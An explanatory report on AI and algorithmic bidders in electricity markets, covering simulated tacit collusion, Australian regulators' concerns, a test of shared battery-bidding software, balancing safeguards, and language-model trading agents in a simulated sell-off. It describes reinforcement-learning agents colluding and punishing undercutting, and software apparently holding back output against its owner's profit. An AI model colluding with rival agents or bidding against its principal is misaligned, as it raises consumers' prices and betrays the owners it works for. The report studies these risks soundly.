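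After each auction, an agent saw its own sales and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. Game theorists call this a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, because an agent has to infer from prices whether a rival undercut it.

The agents used TD3, a reinforcement learning method in which one neural network chooses the action and others, called critics, estimate how much profit it will bring. They trained for 100,000 auctions, or just under a year of five-minute intervals. During training, the critics could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share. After training, each agent bid using only its own history. The experiment therefore shows what trained agents can do without communicating, but is weaker evidence that agents trained separately by competing firms would learn to do the same.

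The 18 market cases combined three levels of demand, three levels of cost difference between generators, and a grid with or without line limits. Demand was between 66 and 96 MW, so without line limits any three generators could have supplied everyone. Prices in the cases without line limits were generally only modestly above the level that honest bids would have produced. With line limits, prices were substantially higher, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. When a line is full, the generator behind it may be the only one able to serve some customers, so these higher prices do not by themselves indicate collusion.

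Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for cases where the agents' bids were fairly stable, were not all at the maximum, and left at least one agent able to gain by undercutting. This left three cases, all with line limits, for three further tests:

- They forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
- They retrained the agents with almost no memory and little interest in future profit, expecting lower bids, and repeated the forced undercutting.
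- They let all the agents take turns maximising their immediate profit, to see whether undercutting paid at first but left them worse off later.

| Case | Rivals punished undercutting | Bids of short-sighted agents | Undercutting paid at first, then backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | yes | no consistent fall | yes |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | yes, two of three rivals | no consistent fall | yes |
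| Medium demand, large cost differences | no | almost unchanged | no |

They classify both low-demand cases as consistent with tacit collusion and attribute the high prices in the remaining case to market power. They chose the most suspicious cases, so the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

The short-sighted agents' bids did not consistently fall even though their punishments disappeared, so much of the high price seems not to have depended on the threat of punishment. This is the weak point of the argument for collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count the disappearance of punishments as support for collusion, but agents with hardly any memory can hardly punish. They accept that market power from the line limits partly supported the high price. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, removing memory eliminated most of the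 extra profit.

Demand, costs and the grid also stayed constant within each case. In a real market these change, so an agent that suddenly sells less has to work out whether a rival undercut it or a solar farm produced more power because the clouds cleared.

### Why Commission staff consider Australia vulnerable

The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, published its staff chapter on algorithmic collusion in September 2025. Staff had finished it more than a year earlier, according to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*.

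The staff list several conditions that economists associate with collusion. One generator's electricity is as good as another's, so sellers compete almost entirely on price. Consumers barely react to wholesale prices. New plants are expensive and can take more than three years to connect. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 per cent of the electricity in 2023. Sellers have also interacted 288 times a day since five-minute settlement began, up from 48.

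Firms can also see a lot about one another. AEMO publishes detailed data on network constraints with its forecasts, and software companies can process the data so that a firm can "virtually see" its competitors' expected output for the rest of the day. For a fee, firms can use an offline version of the dispatch engine to test how a bid would affect the price.

The staff worry most about small changes to bids. Suppose a generator sells 500 MW at $60/MWh and its cost is $40/MWh, so it earns $10,000 an hour. It then moves 50 MW into a price band too high to sell. If no competitor follows, it earns 450 × $20 = $9,000 an hour, only $1,000 less. If enough competitors do the same and the price rises to $80/MWh, it earns 450 × $40 = $18,000 an hour. Because a failed attempt loses so little, a learning agent could afford to try this many times.

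Evidence from other markets is mixed. The chapter describes two Amazon booksellers whose fixed pricing rules pushed a textbook to $23 million in 2011. One set its price at 1.27 times its competitors' average, while the other stayed just below the lowest competing price. This was a runaway feedback loop, and neither seller could expect to profit from it. A study of German petrol stations is more relevant. It found that average margins rose by 9 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29 per cent where only two stations competed locally.

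Long-term contracts weaken the incentive to collude. If a generator has already sold 400 of its 450 MW at a fixed price, a $20 per MWh rise in the market price earns it an extra $1,000 an hour instead of $9,000. The staff expect this effect to weaken if high prices last, because new contracts will then cost more.

Collusion would be hard to detect, because inspecting an algorithm's inputs may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and regulators cannot realistically make firms reset their software to find out. The chapter also cites a legal scholar, Chan, who argues that Australian competition law does not prohibit this kind of collusion. Chan proposes widening the ban on "concerted practices" and requiring generators to tell the competition regulator when they change how they use AI. The staff recommend a working group of the three regulators.

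### The replies

In *Bidding algorithms*, Kelly calls the concern "a long bow to draw". Owners still impose their own limits and strategies on the software, and their aims differ. One battery may protect a retailer against high prices, while another has sold its output under a long-term contract or provides network services. If most batteries followed one strategy, an owner could profit by choosing another. Kelly adds that the market has too many participants for tacit collusion to be likely, and that batteries are reducing the dominance of the old generating companies.

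Fluence (2026) told the Australian government that algorithmic collusion "is not occurring" in the market. It says its customers choose the price bands and often override the software, and that a human trader is on shift around the clock. As evidence, it points to several days of extreme prices in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and used a narrower range of prices. It also expects companies with no previous experience of bidding large batteries to control around 40 per cent of large-battery capacity by the end of 2027.

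These are good reasons to doubt that the simulations describe the present market, but some are weaker than they look. Commission staff had heard that firms with bidding software sometimes have no trader on duty overnight, although the rules require one. Counting participants across the whole market also overstates competition in a single interval. The AER describes each region as many markets, divided by time of day and the service sold. Different owners may use the same software, so more owners do not necessarily mean more independent strategies.

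### A test on real bids

Eschenbaum tested that last possibility in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), using Australian bids from April 2025 to February 2026. He used public sources to link 42 large batteries to 11 software providers. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic together ran about two thirds of the batteries' capacity. Fluence's share was 63 per cent in New South Wales, and Tesla's was 59 per cent in Queensland and 57 per cent in Victoria.

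The test looks for sales that a battery passed up, in four steps:

1. Take an evening interval in which a battery had offered power just above the market price, so that this power did not sell.
2. Move 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the battery's offered power down to the market price.
3. Recalculate the market with a copy of AEMO's dispatch engine.
4. Compare profits, including the estimated value of the energy left in each battery.

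If the owner would have earned more, self-interest alone does not explain the original bid. Suppose selling more would have earned the owner $100, but the lower price would have cost other firms' batteries with the same software $130. Holding back makes sense only if the bidder gives those losses enough weight:

100 − λ × 130 ≤ 0

λ is 0 for a bidder that considers only its owner's profit and 1 for one that gives the other firms' profits equal weight. In this example, λ would have to be at least 0.77.

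Across 15,882 cases, the best estimate of λ was mostly 1 when a provider ran between about 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. Eschenbaum found no such effect below 30 per cent. Above 70 per cent, one owner usually dominated the provider's share, so there were too few cases to test.

A lower price hurts every battery, whichever software it uses, so Eschenbaum repeated the calculation with 500 groups of batteries that used other software but had similar capacity, and none explained the bids as well. The pattern was strongest in bids that the software had changed within 15 minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate, so hindsight is an unlikely explanation.

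The estimated cost to consumers is A$5.5 million a year. That is small for a national market in which, by Kelly's figures, an average 100 MW battery earned about A$15 million in 2024. The estimate excludes six days of sustained extreme prices and counts only the effect of one battery holding back at a time. The cost would probably grow if the same providers kept their shares of a larger fleet.

This is the best evidence so far that something of the kind happens in Australia, but it does not prove tacit collusion. Even with λ at 1, allowing for concern about other customers' profits removed at most about 30 per cent of the measured conflict between the bids and self-interest. The result also depends on estimates of what stored energy was worth and on the assumption that owners rarely override the software, although Fluence says they often do.

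The study also does not test whether the batteries punished undercutting. They could behave like plants with a common owner without any threat between them. The study does not show how the software produced this behaviour either. A provider could have designed it, but software designed only to maximise each owner's profit might do something similar by mistake. If two batteries always discharge together and the price falls by $2, software that learns from one battery's records may attribute the whole $2 to that battery. It would then hold back more than is best for its owner. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit Fluence's description of software that forecasts and optimises without reinforcement learning.

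### More sellers and flexible households

Easier entry should help limit collusion, since profits in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues fell as firms joined. But if Eschenbaum is right, a new battery owner who buys the dominant software adds capacity without adding much independent bidding. Regulators would then have to watch each software provider's share of the bids close to the market price, as well as each owner's share.

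Flexible demand reduces what colluding sellers can earn. In the opening example, buyers took 90 MW at any price up to $300, so the two sellers earned $23,400 an hour between them. If demand instead fell by 1 MW for every $2 the price rose above $40, the pair's most profitable price would be $130. They would sell 45 MW at that price and earn 45 × $90 = $4,050 an hour. Collusion would do far less harm, but it would be about as stable as before, because undercutting would still roughly double a seller's profit.

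For this reason, Commission staff recommend more responsive demand, and household batteries could provide much of it. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Inquiry into the National Electricity Market report* (2026) reports a significant increase in battery installations. It also examines virtual power plants, programmes through which a company operates many household batteries together.

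Companies that manage household batteries could also end up colluding. Abada and Lambin, in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, simulated a few competing companies that each ran a fleet of these batteries. The Q-learning agents saw only past prices and were set to maximise their own customers' benefit, yet they reached seemingly collusive results. Adding a participant that worked for society as a whole made little difference. The results improved when each small battery had its own independent algorithm, or when a regulated participant intervened while the agents were still learning. In the published version (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Abada and Lambin suggest that the cause could be too little experimentation rather than sophisticated strategy. Household batteries are therefore a safeguard against collusion mainly if many independent programs control them, and even those programs need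 some variety so that they don't all act alike.

### The conflict over published data

Commission staff also want AEMO to publish only as much information as efficient bidding requires. Their examples include delaying the release of past bids and publishing only the network limits that are currently restricting the market. They warn against revealing how much energy a competitor can store or generate.

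By the time the Commission published this advice, AEMO had moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 it began releasing the total charge of each region's batteries every five minutes and the charge of individual batteries the next day. Eschenbaum measured how closely the timing of rebids matched between pairs of batteries before and after the change, with 1 meaning perfectly matched and 0 meaning unrelated.

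| Pair of batteries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The batteries also seem to have used their energy better. Before the change, a battery could have earned at least a dollar more in 21.7 per cent of the sampled intervals by shifting some power between price bands in the energy market, compared with 8.8 per cent afterwards. The earlier period covers only April to June, so the season may explain part of the improvement. Independent optimisers that receive the same new information will often react together, so closer timing is not evidence of collusion.

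Balancing and collusion require partly different information. A battery operator trying to help balance the grid needs to know how much power the whole system lacks, and gains little from knowing which rival offered what. A colluding seller needs to know whether a rival has undercut the collusive price. This suggests publishing system totals immediately and details about individual firms later, or not at all.

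The separation is incomplete because totals also help a seller monitor its rivals. Suppose one of the two sellers in the opening example expects to sell 45 MW at $300 but sells only 25. Demand may have fallen to 50 MW, or the rival may have sold 65 MW at a discount. If the operator then publishes that demand is still 90 MW, the seller knows that its rival undercut. Sometimes sellers don't even need totals. The agents in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's study punished undercutting when they saw only their own results and prices, which an operator has to tell sellers to run a market.

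Withholding data could keep prices high if they result from poor learning. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites auction experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which agents stopped colluding once they could see the previous highest bid and calculate what other bids would have earned. The right policy therefore depends on whether prices stay high because agents punish undercutting, which is harder with less information, or because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable, which more information helps them discover.

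Withholding data also does different harm in different markets. In Belgium and the Netherlands, late or imprecise data can make passive balancing overshoot, which is a reason for caution about measures such as the Dutch data delay. Australian batteries bid in advance, so hiding a rival's charge level would mainly worsen forecasts and the timing of sales.

Publishing less data would affect some bidders more than others. A software provider receives live measurements from the batteries it runs, whatever AEMO publishes. If it runs half the batteries in a region, hiding their charge levels from the public leaves it better informed than any independent competitor. Limits on public data would therefore need to come with a rule that the software bidding for one customer cannot use another customer's data or bid to increase the other customer's profit.

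## Safeguards that slow, spread or limit the response

On 3 December 2024, TenneT began publishing its live balancing data with a delay of five minutes instead of about two. It expected fewer firms to react to the older data, which would reduce the gigawatt swings on the Dutch grid. In March 2025, Netbeheer Nederland asked the regulator to also limit how fast plants may react. Both measures are meant to weaken or slow the response. Other safeguards spread it over time, cap it, or let the operator plan for it.

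| Safeguard | Evidence | Effect so far | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later publication of live data (Netherlands) | live operation | slightly smaller swings after ten weeks, cause uncertain | a longer delay can make swings worse |
| Ramp limits (proposed in the Netherlands, under consideration in Belgium) | calculation only | none measured | hard to enforce, weaker as capacity grows |
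| Random start times (British car chargers) | calculation only | slower rise, often the same peak | adds delay to fast reactions |
| Local power limits (Alberta, Olympic Peninsula) | pilots | peak 17% below the control group in Alberta | needs measurement and control of each local network |
| Imbalance prices that differ by area (Sweden) | live operation | more extreme prices, effect on congestion unclear | few bidders in some areas |
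| Published forecasts (Belgium, Texas, Australia) | simulation and live operation | mixed | a shared forecast can itself cause herding |
| Contracted reserves (Netherlands, Belgium) | live operation | operator sets the size of the contracted response | stricter requirements, often lower earnings |
| Bids from household devices (Australia, due in 2027) | pilots of similar designs | none yet | participation is voluntary |

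### Whether the Dutch delay worked

On 13 February 2025, TenneT told the consultation meeting that the balance had improved slightly but was still outside the range it could manage well. By then the delay had been in force for ten weeks, in winter. TenneT had seen the fast switching mainly when prices for reducing output were low, as they often are on sunny days, so some improvement might have come in winter even without the delay.

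A longer delay alone should have made the swings worse. In the delay model, lengthening the delay from two to five minutes cuts the strongest response at which swings still die away by more than half. If the market was on the edge of stability before December, bidders had to react less than half as strongly afterwards for the swings to fade. So if the swings really did ease, bidders were probably reacting less.

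Some bidders pulled back, but it is not clear that the delay was the reason. VEMW's members had cut back because reacting was no longer profitable, and Zonneplan's revenue from reacting began falling four months before the delay. Bidders therefore already had a reason to leave, though the delay may have persuaded more firms to stop.

European data do not settle the question. The continental grid's frequency was more than 0.05 Hz away from its standard for 13,922 minutes in 2025, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. The total for the previous year was 14,670 minutes (ENTSO-E, *LFC Annual Report 2024*, 2025), and the limit is 15,000. The Netherlands is only one of many countries that affect this figure. When Europe exceeded the limit in 2023, Bulgaria and France contributed the most.

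ENTSO-E's tests for individual areas would also miss most of the Dutch swings. The main test uses the average error left in each quarter-hour after reserves have acted. The 2024 limit allowed the Dutch average to be more than 88 MW from zero in up to 30 per cent of quarter-hours. The Netherlands was not among the areas that reported corrective measures for 2024 or 2025, but a 1 GW surplus followed by an equal shortage in the same quarter-hour averages out to zero. A second test uses one-minute averages, but it counts a large error only if it does not return close to zero within 15 minutes, and the Dutch swings reversed faster than that.

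A convincing test would compare the one-minute imbalance over a full year before and after the change, at similar levels of wind, sun and battery capacity. TenneT called the delay temporary and wanted to return to the shorter delay once the swings were manageable. It is unclear whether TenneT has done so.

TenneT also considered ending publication, but concluded that it would then have to buy more balancing energy. This would use up flexible plants the country also needs to cover shortages and relieve overloaded lines. Ending publication would probably also require a rule change, because a code amendment in the Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant (2022), obliges TenneT to publish the data.

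### Limiting how fast plants react

The proposed ramp limit would cover any generator, battery or flexible consumer that reacts to TenneT's live data. A unit of up to 500 MW could change its power by at most 20 per cent of its capacity per minute, and a larger one by at most 100 MW per minute. A unit that cannot change its power this slowly would not be allowed to react to the data. The limit would not apply when a unit follows a network operator's instructions or corrects its own firm's imbalance.

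TenneT chose 20 per cent because its automatic reserves must be able to change at least that fast. The reserves have a chance to keep up if the market moves no faster than they do.

In the earlier example of ten 30 MW batteries, the grid is 100 MW short and the data are two minutes old. With the limit, each battery can change its power by at most 6 MW a minute, so all ten together can change by 60 MW a minute. They remove the shortage after 1 minute and 40 seconds, but the data don't show this until two minutes later. By then they are supplying 220 MW, 120 MW too much. They reverse at the same speed and overshoot by 120 MW in the other direction.

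| Ramp limit | Data delay | Largest surplus | Largest shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 minutes | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| 20% per minute | 2 minutes | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| none | 5 minutes | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| 20% per minute | 5 minutes | 200 MW | 300 MW |

The limit removes well over half of the swing with the shorter delay, but most of that benefit disappears with the longer one, because the batteries have time to reach full power before data showing the surplus reaches them. TenneT's two measures therefore work against each other unless the delay makes enough bidders stop responding.

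As long as the batteries do not reach full power, the size of the overshoot is

overshoot = 20% of the reacting capacity × delay in minutes

With a two-minute delay, the overshoot is 40 per cent of the reacting capacity. Twenty batteries would overshoot by 240 MW instead of 120 MW, and 2,500 MW of batteries could overshoot by 1 GW while obeying the limit. This supports the main objection of the trade associations Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, which expect the swings to return as wind, solar and storage grow. They want an assurance that the operators will not then tighten the limit further. TenneT said it had no plans to change the 20 per cent figure while the speed of its reserves stayed the same, but it regards the limit itself as permanent.

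The associations also doubt that anyone could enforce the rule. A battery that ramps up at full speed in response to the live data would break it, but the meter reading would be the same if the battery were correcting an error in its owner's forecast, which is allowed. The associations call the speed of fast plants "a feature and not a bug" and argue that forcing these plants to behave like gas plants would waste their main advantage. They add that some firms would have to change their equipment and central software.

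The cost to an owner depends on how the battery earns money. A battery that starts from zero at the beginning of a quarter-hour needs five minutes to reach full power and delivers a sixth less energy than it could without the limit. The limit affects batteries that wait until the last three minutes much more. A 100 MW battery could then reach only 60 MW and deliver 1.5 MWh instead of 5 MWh. It would also need three minutes to ramp back down, delivering another 1.5 MWh in the next quarter-hour at a price the owner does not yet know. Short bursts at the end of a quarter-hour would become much less attractive.

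VEMW was fairly positive about the proposal, provided it covered only reactions to the live data. The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), had already dropped a broader rule that required storage between 1 and 50 MW to change its output by between 1 and 20 per cent per minute. Energie-Nederland had objected that the rule made the energy transition needlessly expensive, and the network operators had agreed that it was unnecessary.

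ACM's *Systeemcode elektriciteit 2026*, a new set of grid rules adopted in February 2026, treats storage of 50 MW and above like larger power stations, which under the previous code had to be able to limit their ramp rate. A requirement to be able to ramp slowly does not oblige a unit to do so, and it is unclear whether the proposed limit on reactions to live data has become law. According to Tolstrup and colleagues, Elia is considering ramp limits for batteries in Belgium because many units reacting together can cause large swings within a quarter-hour.

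### Random start times

When devices wait a random time before switching on, demand rises gradually instead of jumping. Suppose 10,000 car chargers of 7 kW each respond to the same cheap period. Without a random delay, they add 70 MW at once. If their starts are spread evenly over 30 minutes, demand rises by about 2.3 MW a minute, which gives power stations and reserves time to respond.

The peak falls only if some cars finish before others start:

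share of chargers running at the peak = charging time / length of the start window, up to a maximum of 100%

If each car charges for 15 minutes, at most half of them run together and the peak is 35 MW. If each charges for three hours, all 10,000 are running together after the first half-hour, so the peak is still 70 MW. Halving that peak would require a six-hour start window. Random starts help the operator balance the grid, but they do little to protect a street transformer that cannot carry all the cars at once.

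Great Britain made random delays compulsory in the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, which cover new home and workplace chargers. By default, a charger waits up to ten minutes before it responds. This limit must be remotely extendable to 30 minutes, and the owner can override the delay. New chargers must also come with a default schedule that avoids weekday peaks, including the hours from 4 to 10 p.m. This schedule gives many cars the same starting time, and the random delay keeps them from all starting in the same minute.

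The owner loses little when a cheap period lasts all night. A ten-minute window delays charging by five minutes on average, and the car can still get the energy it needs by morning unless charging takes the whole night.

Random delays suit live balancing less well. Spreading the batteries' starts over ten minutes limits the fleet's ramp rate to 10 per cent of its capacity per minute, half the proposed Dutch limit. But if the data are already two minutes old, the average battery responds seven minutes after the event. It may start long after other batteries have removed the shortage, unless it checks the latest price before switching on.

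### Power limits from the local network

A power limit caps the total load regardless of the price or the software's output. Suppose a street has 20 home batteries of 5 kW each, and its transformer has 60 kW to spare. If a national price makes all 20 charge at once, they draw 100 kW. If the network operator limits each to 3 kW, they still all charge at once but draw only 60 kW.

The pilots provide good evidence for this safeguard. In Alberta, scheduling cars within a power limit lowered the peak, while a cheap period without such a limit raised it. The Olympic Peninsula auction almost always kept demand below its feeder limit, although missing meter readings and simulated generators make that record look better than it was.

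Germany uses a simple version in everyday operation. Since January 2024, operators of local networks at risk of overload have been able to reduce the power that new heat pumps, car chargers and batteries draw to as little as 4.2 kW each. In return, owners pay lower network charges. The rule limits only power drawn from the grid, so it does not help when batteries export too much. This is a serious gap for networks like those CE Delft studied, where batteries following the imbalance price could raise the yearly peak more by exporting power than by drawing it.

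ACM's *Definitief codebesluit real time interface* clarifies the conditions for a connection that lets Dutch network operators control how much power generators and storage feed into the grid. ACM says this improves grid security and helps relieve congestion.

Another approach is to sell access that the operator can withdraw. ACM's *Overzicht netcongestiemaatregelen* describes a contract for large users of the Dutch high-voltage grid that guarantees access for at least 85 per cent of the hours in a year at about half the normal network tariff. The operator must announce the unavailable hours no later than the day before. TenneT's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* lists the launch of these contracts among the main events of March 2025.

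This can be a good deal for a battery owner, because a battery can often move its trading to other hours. But it would be a clumsy way to prevent peaks caused by the imbalance price. The contract allows up to 1,314 blocked hours a year, while the neighbourhood peaks in the CE Delft study lasted at most 25 to 50 hours in total. The operator would also have to choose the hours a day in advance, but the imbalance price appears minutes before the batteries react. A real-time limit could apply for far fewer hours.

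Voluntary limits also depend on take-up, and Netbeheer Nederland's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (September 2025) reported that customers still made little use of flexible contracts. Compulsory limits avoid this problem but raise a fairness problem, because the owner of a battery on a street with a weak network earns less than the owner of an identical battery elsewhere. Limits that change with conditions also require measurements on each local network and a reliable way to send instructions to thousands of devices. A fixed limit needs neither, but it restricts batteries even when the network has spare capacity.

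### Imbalance prices that depend on congestion

Instead of limiting a battery's power, an operator could change the price it receives when the local network is full:

local price = national imbalance price + local congestion component

Suppose the country is short of power and the imbalance price is €400 per MWh, but solar panels are already exporting as much as a neighbourhood's transformer can carry. A local component of −€450 brings the price there down to −€50, so a battery loses money by discharging. In a neighbourhood with spare capacity, the local component is zero and a battery still earns €400 per MWh.

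The price signal sent to a battery must match the price its owner pays or receives. The Capital battery in New South Wales lost money because the dispatch engine acted on a local price while the owner paid the regional one. If a Dutch battery received a local signal but was settled at the national price, its owner would soon learn to ignore the signal.

Sweden gives a rough idea of what happens when imbalance prices depend more on location. It has four areas with separate imbalance prices, and in March 2025 it joined a new Nordic market for balancing energy, which began to correct imbalances area by area. Tolstrup and colleagues report that the average price rose only from €24 to €30 per MWh, but the standard deviation of prices rose from €54 to €147. The lowest price fell from about −€1,000 to −€10,000, and the highest rose from about €1,200 to €5,500.

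They attribute some of the increase to thin supply in southern Sweden, where meeting even a small local need can require very expensive bids when the lines from other areas are full. The new market also began setting prices every 15 minutes, and firms needed time to adapt. The figures therefore do not isolate the effect of location, but they do suggest that prices become more extreme as areas get smaller. A market covering a single street would be far smaller, and one owner with several batteries could have considerable market power there.

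European rules also make local pricing difficult because they require one imbalance price for each direction in each price area and settlement period. Operators may add components to this price, such as one for scarcity, but these apply to the whole area. Charging each neighbourhood a different price would mean creating thousands of areas or collecting the local component separately, perhaps through network tariffs. Even then, if all the batteries on a street have the same price threshold, a local price can make them start and stop together, just as a national price does. Preventing this would require a power limit as well as the pricing rule, or a price that rises with the charging rate.

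### Forecasts that account for the response

Elia plans to publish forecasts of the imbalance price, partly to avoid oscillations. It already publishes a forecast of the system imbalance for the current and next quarter-hours, updated every minute, with a probability for its accuracy. A price forecast would let firms compare their costs with the expected reward without calculating the price themselves. Smaller firms would benefit most, since larger ones can afford better forecasts of their own.

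To prevent overshoot, the forecast has to account for how firms will react to it. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short, and the price is €80 plus €3 for each megawatt still short after firms respond. Without any response, the price would be €380. Suppose also that ten 30 MW batteries all discharge when the forecast is above €100. If Elia published any price above €100, the batteries would create a surplus and the price would turn sharply negative. If it published €100 or less, none of them would discharge and the price would be €380, so no forecast could be correct.

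The problem disappears if the owners' thresholds differ. If the batteries require €40, €70, €100, €130 and so on, the first three respond to a forecast of €110. They supply 90 MW, the grid remains 10 MW short, and the price is €80 + 10 × €3 = €110, as Elia had forecast. The forecast then has much the same effect as an auction, although Elia has to estimate the thresholds because nobody has submitted a bid.

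Public forecasts have had mixed results. In the Texas simulation, alerts that ignored customers' reactions created new peaks, and the best result came when customers did not all follow the same forecast. In South Australia in July 2024, AEMO's forecasts helped lead a whole battery fleet to sell too early. Publishing a likely price range, rather than only one figure, might make owners' decisions more varied.

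Cross-border trade will make Elia's task harder. A European platform now selects automatic reserves from many countries together, so a shortage elsewhere can raise the Belgian price even when Belgium is balanced. Tolstrup and colleagues warn that reacting to such prices can be risky or counterproductive. A battery that correctly follows the price may worsen the imbalance in its own country.

When Elia decides how much reserve to activate, it also wants to take into account how it predicts firms will respond. If the grid is 100 MW short and Elia expects batteries to supply 70 MW, it would activate only 30 MW, so that batteries and reserves don't both cover the full shortage. But if the batteries supply less than expected, the shortage lasts longer.

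TenneT is considering simpler changes. It could publish its data every 30 seconds, report how strongly the grid is oscillating, or stop publishing while the grid oscillates. It is also adjusting its own control system to activate less reserve during strong swings. A warning that the grid is oscillating would let an owner pause a battery that would otherwise keep switching. But the first firm to pause gives up possible income, while all the others benefit from the calmer grid.

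Switching off the data for a while would remove the shared signal, but firms with good forecasts of their own could keep reacting. The timing of balancing data is still under discussion, and in September 2026 ACM opened a consultation on *Wijziging publicatietijdstip biedprijsladders balanceringsenergie* (2026), its draft decision about when to publish the list of balancing bids and their prices.

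### From reacting to prices to contracted reserves

The grid operator controls how batteries that sell automatic reserve respond to an imbalance. Battery owners submit bids, and the operator's control system selects the bids it needs and sends new instructions every few seconds. This prevents the contracted batteries from accidentally overshooting together. For example, if the grid is 100 MW short and ten batteries are offered at 30 MW each, the operator can activate 100 MW and leave the other 200 MW unused.

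TenneT wants more batteries and renewable plants to supply reserves. It plans to auction reserves in four-hour blocks, so a battery or solar farm need not be available all day, and to base penalties on the energy a supplier fails to deliver. A new online portal would let companies register changes to their fleets more quickly, which would help a company that adds home batteries every week.

The trade associations support easier access if the quality of the reserves does not suffer. They say a battery may earn less by supplying reserves than by reacting to the imbalance price, because it sells less energy per quarter-hour. They would also like a faster reserve product, similar to those in Britain and the Nordic countries, that pays batteries for their speed while keeping them under the operator's control. TenneT answered that such a product helps steady the frequency more than it helps balance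 the country's supply and demand, and would take too long to introduce.

Belgium combines both approaches. Plants larger than 25 MW must offer all their flexibility as reserves, while owners of smaller plants may either offer theirs or react to the price. Germany's experience suggests that requiring everyone to use contracts would be hard to enforce, and small owners face high costs for registering, measuring and bidding.

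Contracting home batteries as reserves solves the national problem but not necessarily the local one. The operator activates the cheapest bids, many of which may come from the same neighbourhood, and CE Delft notes that the signals from this market are short-term and unpredictable. A street with many contracted batteries therefore still needs a power limit.

Taxes may reduce the problem, though they were not designed to. When the Netherlands ends net metering, which lets households subtract the solar power they export from the electricity they use, owners of home batteries will pay more energy tax on the power they trade. Small price differences will then no longer be worth trading on. A possible new network charge per kWh would have a similar effect. Both would also discourage some trades that help the grid, because they apply to helpful and harmful trades alike.

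### Making household devices visible to dispatch

Unlike large Australian batteries, most household batteries and flexible loads do not submit bids, so AEMO sees their reactions only as a sudden change in demand. Suppose 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW discharge whenever the price is above $300. AEMO expects demand of 2,000 MW and sets a price of $310. The batteries then supply 500 MW, demand on the grid falls to 1,500 MW, and power stations must reduce their output. If AEMO assumes that demand will stay at 1,500 MW, the next price may be below $300. The batteries would then stop, and demand would jump back to 2,000 MW.

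If the company managing the batteries bids 500 MW at $300, the dispatch engine can use any part of it. If only 120 MW is needed to avoid starting a more expensive plant, the engine sets the price at $300 and instructs the company to deliver 120 MW. AEMO then knows the response before it happens, and the other 380 MW remains available.

A rule made by the Australian Energy Market Commission in December 2024 lets companies combine small batteries and flexible loads, bid them into the market and receive dispatch instructions. Participation is planned to start in May 2027. The rule also provides payments to encourage early participants and requires the market operator, AEMO, to monitor how much unscheduled price response remains. It brings the two-way approach of the Olympic Peninsula and Ohio auctions to a wholesale market, but companies bid for whole fleets instead of a thermostat bidding for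 each room.

Participation is voluntary, and staying out can be more profitable. In the example, the batteries that bid receive $300 and sell only 120 MW. If they had not bid, AEMO would have set the price at $310, and all 500 MW could have sold at that price. Companies that take part also need systems for bidding and measurement, and they must follow the instructions they receive even if a customer comes home and turns on the oven. The payments therefore have to compensate them for lost flexibility as well as new equipment.

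Visibility also helps only to the extent that bids predict behaviour. Ohio's air conditioners generally drew more power than their bids stated, and several large South Australian batteries had to withdraw offers of power because the batteries were nearly empty. A company with thousands of home batteries can average out many individual surprises, but not a hot evening when every household uses more electricity and leaves less in its battery to sell. AEMO will have to compare instructions with metered results to learn how far it can rely on each fleet before it can safely hold fewer reserves against the fleets' reactions.

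## What these findings predict for other markets with many AI agents

Automated bidders have caused trouble in electricity markets only under certain conditions. If AI agents face the same conditions in a stock market, an online marketplace or a shared computer service, similar trouble is likely. The electricity record supports five predictions.

| Prediction | Condition it needs | Basis in electricity |
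|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on the agents' combined response relative to the size of the market | The response arrives faster than others can absorb it | Reacting batteries in the Belgian simulation cut costs at 200 MW and raised them from 450 MW |
| Agents may keep profiting after their combined effect turns harmful | Someone else bears most of the cost | Battery owners in that simulation still earned money at 450 MW |
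| Similar designs and shared data produce simultaneous moves | Nothing else spreads the moves out | Cars in Alberta started charging together when the cheap period began |
| Coarse averages hide fast swings | The average smooths out or follows the swing | Quarter-hour records barely changed while the Belgian grid swung |
| A few large agents are enough | Each is large compared with what the market can absorb at that moment | Four large Dutch sites switched together during a 1 GW swing |

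Most tests outside electricity are simulations. One experiment used live share prices, but its agents traded with play money. The main live case, the US stock market crash of 2010, involved older trading software and no language models.

### How much selling a market can absorb

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, began by measuring how three language models trade. Each model received a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares. In half the cases, it also received an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When a model sold, it sold all or nearly all of the shares.

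The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these measured responses into a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the agents' turns staggered. The stock was worth $100, and for every dollar the price fell below that, value traders bought 80 shares a second. If selling is steady, the price stops falling once they buy as fast as others sell:

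fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

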